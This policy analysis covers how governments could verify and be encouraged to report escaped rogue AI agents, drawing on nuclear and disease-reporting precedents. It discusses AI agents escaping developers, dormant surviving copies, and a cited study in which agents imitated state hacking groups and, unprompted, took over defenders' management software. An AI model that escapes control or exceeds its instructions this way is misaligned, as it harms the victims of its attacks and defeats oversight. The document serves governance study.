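Suppose Finland's contact point receives a notice in Chile's name, with three Finnish server addresses and a request to isolate the machines. The duty officer first confirms the sender by calling Chile on a number Finland already has, not one given in the message. An agent with access to a ministry's email could write a convincing notice or alter a real one. A digital signature helps, but it proves only that someone with the right key sent the message, not that the contents are true.

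Next, Finnish analysts search their own networks for the indicators, beginning with stored logs to avoid alerting the agent. The less the search covers, the weaker the evidence from finding nothing. For example, officials might initially give the notice a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the search would find a trace of a real agent nine times out of ten, an empty result lowers that chance to about 9 per cent. If it would find one only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41 per cent.

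The third check is to ask the inference providers, because victims cannot identify the account or the operator behind an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the owner of an attacked system has only a record of the agent's requests, and the victim of a romance scam sees only an invented persona. If the provider is abroad, Finland may need that country's government to ask. Even if the provider identifies the account, it may belong to another victim whose access key the agent stole.

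Fourth, officials compare the notice with other sources, such as allied agencies, security companies and public hosting records. Three governments that rely on the same company's blog post count as one source. Comparison is easier if everyone describes their observations in the same way. When the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106 appeared over Europe in 2017, the IAEA asked monitoring networks for their readings. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* notes that the stations had sampled the air over widely varying periods. Governments comparing AI indicators should likewise state which networks and dates they searched.

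Finally, Finland replies with the result: found, not found or unable to search. Chile needs negative answers too, because they may reveal a false alarm that it has to correct elsewhere. A government replying to a rival might say only whether there was a match, since the rival could have sent a false notice to learn what the receiver can see.

Officials would run several of these checks at once. As soon as they have confirmed who sent the warning, they should also ask the hosting company to preserve its records, which it may otherwise delete within days.

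### What the receiver can establish alone

| Claim in the notice | What the receiver can do without the sender | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A server in the receiver's country exchanged files with a victim abroad | Obtain hosting and network records | What the files contained |
| The agent uses a particular inference account | Ask the provider, if it operates under the receiver's law | Who controls the account |
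| The agent got in through a particular software flaw | Test the flaw on its own copy of the software | Whether the agent really used it |
| The attacker is an AI agent | Compare its behaviour with attacks at home | Whether a person directs it |
| The agent came from a named developer | Ask the developer | Whether the developer's answer is complete |
| Nobody ordered the attack | Very little | The agent's instructions and their author |
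| The sender has shut down every copy | Watch for new activity | Whether a dormant copy survives |

A government that receives a warning can most easily check claims about what machines did. It usually needs help to check where an agent came from and who, if anyone, gave it orders, but knowing what the machines did is often enough to act on. Finland, for example, can isolate a server that is attacking a hospital without knowing whether the attacker escaped from a laboratory or works for an intelligence service.

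### A state operation passed off as an escape

A government whose hackers had been caught in a foreign network might falsely announce that an AI agent had escaped from a local company. That would make a hostile act look like an accident, and other governments might thank the government for the warning. A false warning could also cast suspicion on a rival country's AI developer, or persuade the government receiving it to disconnect machines that the sender wanted offline.

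Investigators have traditionally recognised state hacking groups by their tools and habits, but AI agents can now imitate these. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like five known groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They based the instructions on public descriptions of each group. The agents then attacked a simulated company network and a simulated military network, each defended by another AI agent with a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful attacks, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques matched the official profile of the imitated group.

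Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual could now pass for a state hacking group, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They compared the attacks with the same kind of public profile they had used to write the instructions, a weaker test than trying to fool an experienced analyst. Several of them also work for a company that develops such agents. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to attribute an attack on the basis of technique alone.

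Another of their results matters more for rogue systems. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defender's management software and used it to control machines, although none of the group profiles called for this. The habit apparently came from the model or its tools rather than from the group the agent was imitating. Such habits might help an analyst recognise the same kind of agent again. But an escaped agent and a state's agent built on the same model could share them, so the analyst could not tell from them whether anyone was giving the agent orders.

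It therefore helps to divide attribution into separate questions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) does this for cyber operations by states, asking whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one question does not settle the others. According to the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert guide to international law in cyberspace that the paper cites, an operation's origin in government computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was responsible. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the system was OpenAI's and OpenAI had deployed it, but there is no evidence that anyone ordered the attack. A foreign analyst who had answered only the first two questions could easily have assumed that someone had ordered it.

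A trace supports the claim of an escape only if an escape would be more likely to leave it than a state operation would. Good evidence would include logs in which the developer recorded the escape before anyone discovered the attack, damage to the sender's own networks, or permission for outsiders to question the developer's staff. A determined state could fake some of this, but each additional piece of evidence makes the deception harder and gives investigators more to check.

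### When silence pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates a government's decision whether to report an incident. It does not describe any real government. *H* is the harm that early help would avert, *R* is what the government would lose by reporting, *D* is what it would lose if others discovered that it had concealed the incident, and *q* is the chance that they would discover this.

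A government that reports gains *H* and pays *R*. One that stays silent can expect to lose *q* × *D*. Reporting is the better choice when *H* − *R* is greater than −*qD*, or

*H* + *qD* > *R*

Let *H* = 4, *D* = 10 and *R* = 9. If the chance of discovery is 0.3, the left side is 4 + 3 = 7, which is less than 9, so the government does better by staying silent. If the chance is 0.6, the left side is 4 + 6 = 10, so it does better by reporting. The two choices are equally good when the chance of discovery is (*R* − *H*) / *D*, or 0.5.

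Independent detection can thus change a government's choice without making it more generous. The monitors only have to catch enough escapes to make concealment a worse choice than reporting, but they must also trace the escapes to their source. If other countries have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rogue agent and then a 50 per cent chance of showing where it came from, *q* is only 0.4. The left side is then 8, and the government still does better by staying silent.

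The model leaves out several things. It treats a government as one person who knows what has happened, but news of an incident may never reach the people who decide whether to report it. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists described shortages of staff and diagnostic capacity, as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles, below the national level. The model also allows only reporting or permanent silence, but governments can delay. They may care about harm abroad, which *H* does not count, or about how others will treat their next warning. They often have to decide before they know whether the incident is real.

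### Chernobyl and the convention that followed

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The minutes of a meeting two days later, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (National Security Archive), show the Soviet leaders deciding to announce it. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a quick statement. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. The cloud had reached Vilnius the day before the meeting, so *q* in the model was close to 1.

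The delay was only partly calculated. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told the meeting that Saturday's information had been fairly calm, and that the situation had proved more complicated once senior officials flew to the site. The leaders also gave little thought to other countries. Andrei Gromyko suggested informing friendly governments that had bought Soviet reactor equipment, but Gorbachev wanted to tell the Soviet public first. The recorded decision was to publish a press announcement, with no separate notice to neighbouring states.

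Meanwhile, Sweden had detected the radiation itself. A worker set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, and analysts traced the material to a source outside Scandinavia, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* reports that Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. On the evening of 28 April, Soviet television broadcast a 14-second statement.

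The 1986 Convention was meant to prevent a repeat, and by the end of 2024 it had 134 parties. IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that the agency learned in 2024 of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. Its sources included earthquake alerts and news reports as well as national authorities, so the figure does not measure how reliably states notify it. Only 42 per cent of the agency's emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51 per cent the year before. Governments should expect trouble with a new network for AI if so many nuclear contact points do not confirm a test after almost four decades.

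The ruthenium cloud of 2017 is a harder test, because no country has accepted responsibility for it. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) describes it as probably the largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing of nuclear fuel. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant is. The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region, and none reported an event that could explain the cloud. Russia's state nuclear company denied any incident at its sites.

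Hopp and colleagues then examined air filters from Vienna. The mix of stable ruthenium isotopes matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed type of civilian power reactor and did not fit the production of plutonium for weapons. They concluded that the release most likely came from Mayak. The Convention covers only releases that could matter for safety in another country, so Russia may not have had a duty to notify. But the episode shows that a government may not admit to a release even when scientists can narrow the source down to one plant. An escaped AI agent leaves no isotopes, so its home government might find it much easier to keep up a denial.

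### SARS and the power to publish first

*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) recounts that WHO's early-warning system picked up signs of a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request. After reports in the Hong Kong media, WHO asked again on 10 February 2003. The next day China reported 300 cases and five deaths, and it later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November, 87 days before that report. WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, but China refused to allow an on-site investigation.

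SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. No one can say how much of this an earlier report would have prevented. The doctor who carried the virus to Hong Kong travelled in late February, after China had notified WHO.

WHO had found the outbreak early but could not normally tell other countries without China's consent. A monitor that has to keep its findings to itself does little to deter concealment. An AI safety institute or inference provider that discovered an escaped agent but had promised confidentiality would have the same problem. The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005, allow WHO to share information about a serious risk even if the affected country does not cooperate.

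Ge built a formal model of this reform, with an outbreak country, WHO and a group of powerful states that can respond with help or travel bans. Let *α* be how closely the outbreak country is tied to the powerful states, from 0 to 1, and *μ* how likely they think it is that the outbreak is severe. In the model, their help is proportional to *μ*(1 + *α*) and their bans to *μ* − *α*, with no bans if that number is negative. The powerful states are less willing to impose bans on a close partner because doing so also disrupts their own economies. If everyone knows the outbreak is severe (*μ* = 1), a country with *α* = 0.2 faces bans four times as strong as one with *α* = 0.8, and gets less help. Well-connected countries therefore report willingly, while isolated ones report only when they expect WHO to publish anyway.

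Ge tested the prediction on 2,874 outbreak reports on WHO's website, using votes at the United Nations to measure each country's political distance from the United States. After the reform, reports rose among distant countries relative to closer ones. Distance from China or Russia had no such effect. The estimated effect more than quadruples when the analysis allows for each country's trend over time, so its direction is more credible than its size. The count might also reflect WHO's activity, although the result held when Ge removed reports with no sign of government cooperation.

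The reform has a drawback in the model, because isolated countries end up facing strong bans and receiving little help when they report. If AI monitoring worked the same way, it could bring more warnings from countries that Washington distrusts, but also give those countries more reason to resent the system.

### South Africa's reward for reporting Omicron

South Africa told WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron on 24 November 2021. The earliest South African sample found since dates from 8 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. By 26 November the United States had restricted entry from southern Africa, but this was too late to keep the variant out. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that the first person known to have Omicron in the United States had returned from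 South Africa on 22 November.

South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It also complained that other countries were treated very differently, although the variant had appeared there in people with no recent links to southern Africa. Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues largely agree in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (2022). They write that governments acted without considering WHO's guidance and despite evidence that the variant had spread well beyond the targeted countries. But they do not reject all travel restrictions. The health regulations permit those based on scientific evidence if no less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

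WHO's own announcements can have a similar effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022) found that more countries restricted their borders, contrary to WHO's recommendations, after it declared Covid-19 an emergency and later a pandemic. Some might have done so anyway as cases rose.

Other countries can impose restrictions on the invented sender after an honest report or after discovering a concealed incident, so restrictions add to both *R* and *D*. Suppose they account for 5 points of each in the earlier example. If they triple to 15 points, *R* becomes 19 and *D* becomes 20, and the break-even chance of discovery rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Without restrictions, *R* falls to 4 and *D* to 5, and reporting is the better choice at any chance of discovery above zero. For AI, the restrictions might be a ban on a developer's products or a block on all traffic from a country's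 hosting companies.

### What happened when reporting brought vaccines

The clearest evidence that rewards and penalties affect whether governments report outbreaks comes from meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines whether 54 countries reported any cases to WHO each year. In 1988, after an outbreak during the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. A vaccine cost $55, and reporting meningitis risked drawing attention to a country's travellers. In 1996 an international programme began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show a serious outbreak.

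The share of countries reporting fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi requirement, relative to the earlier trend, and rose by about 6 points a year under the vaccine programme. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no comparable change. The fall was steepest in countries outside the "meningitis belt", the region where large outbreaks are common. The model would predict this when *q* is low, because a country with few past cases could more plausibly claim to have none.

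Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that such a study cannot prove causation. With measles as the comparison, the fall after 1988 shrinks to 3.4 points and is only weakly significant, while the later rise remains clear. WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine programme began. That probably contributed to the rise, but the rise was larger outside the belt, where the researchers would have expected better procedures to matter less.

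### Five remedies and the objections to them

| Remedy | Effect in the model | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from blame | Lowers *R* | It may shelter negligence |
| Promised help | Raises *H* | It costs money and invites exaggerated claims |
| No automatic sanctions | Lowers *R* | Other countries need to protect themselves |
| Outside monitoring | Raises *q* | It may reveal an incident without proving its origin |
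| Inspection | Raises *q*, mainly by improving attribution | It is slow and intrusive, and the host may refuse |

Protection from blame should cover reporting an incident, but not causing it. Governments could agree not to use a notice sent promptly as evidence against its sender, but they could still use logs they obtained elsewhere. A careless developer would still answer to its own regulator. The protection could lapse if the sender waited more than, say, 24 hours, so that a government could not gain it by reporting only when it was about to be found out.

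Promising help is the best-supported way to get governments to report, but the evidence comes from countries with meningitis outbreaks, which needed vaccine that many of them could not easily afford. The equivalent for Chile or Malaysia might be a forensic team, replacement computers for a hospital and a capable AI model to analyse the logs. The United States and China would need such help much less, so promising it would do least to persuade the two countries most likely to have built the escaped model. Donors could discourage governments from exaggerating incidents as the vaccine programme did, by asking for evidence that the incident had passed an agreed threshold.

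A promise of no automatic sanctions is harder to keep. The health regulations already limit excessive restrictions, but governments ignored those limits when Omicron appeared. A narrower promise may have a better chance of being kept. A government receiving a warning could block a specific server at once, but a ban on a whole company or country would need a published reason and would expire after 72 hours unless renewed. The same rule would have to apply to every country where copies were running, which would address South Africa's complaint about unequal treatment.

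Ge's study supports outside monitoring if the monitors can publish what they find. Journalists can also help, since a free press is associated with shorter delays in reporting outbreaks. But AI is harder to monitor than disease or radiation. Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. A government might also try to obstruct the monitors. To prevent this, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to accommodate one another's information gathering.

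Inspectors could settle questions that monitors cannot, such as whether a developer's logs match its government's account. They would probably arrive too late to give a first warning, and China's refusal in 2003 shows how easily a host can keep them out. Interviews with employees are a less intrusive option. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests protecting company secrets by agreeing on what inspectors may ask and limiting staff to disclosing a very small amount of information. It doubts that interviews would overcome a major effort to divide up knowledge among staff and secure their loyalty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political will from the start, which a government hiding an escape would lack.

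These remedies work better in some combinations than in others. More monitoring combined with harsher sanctions could leave a government no more willing to report. In the example with tripled restrictions, even a 70 per cent chance of discovery would not be enough. Governments would therefore do well to agree on limits to sanctions, and on what help a sender can expect, before they invest heavily in monitoring one another.
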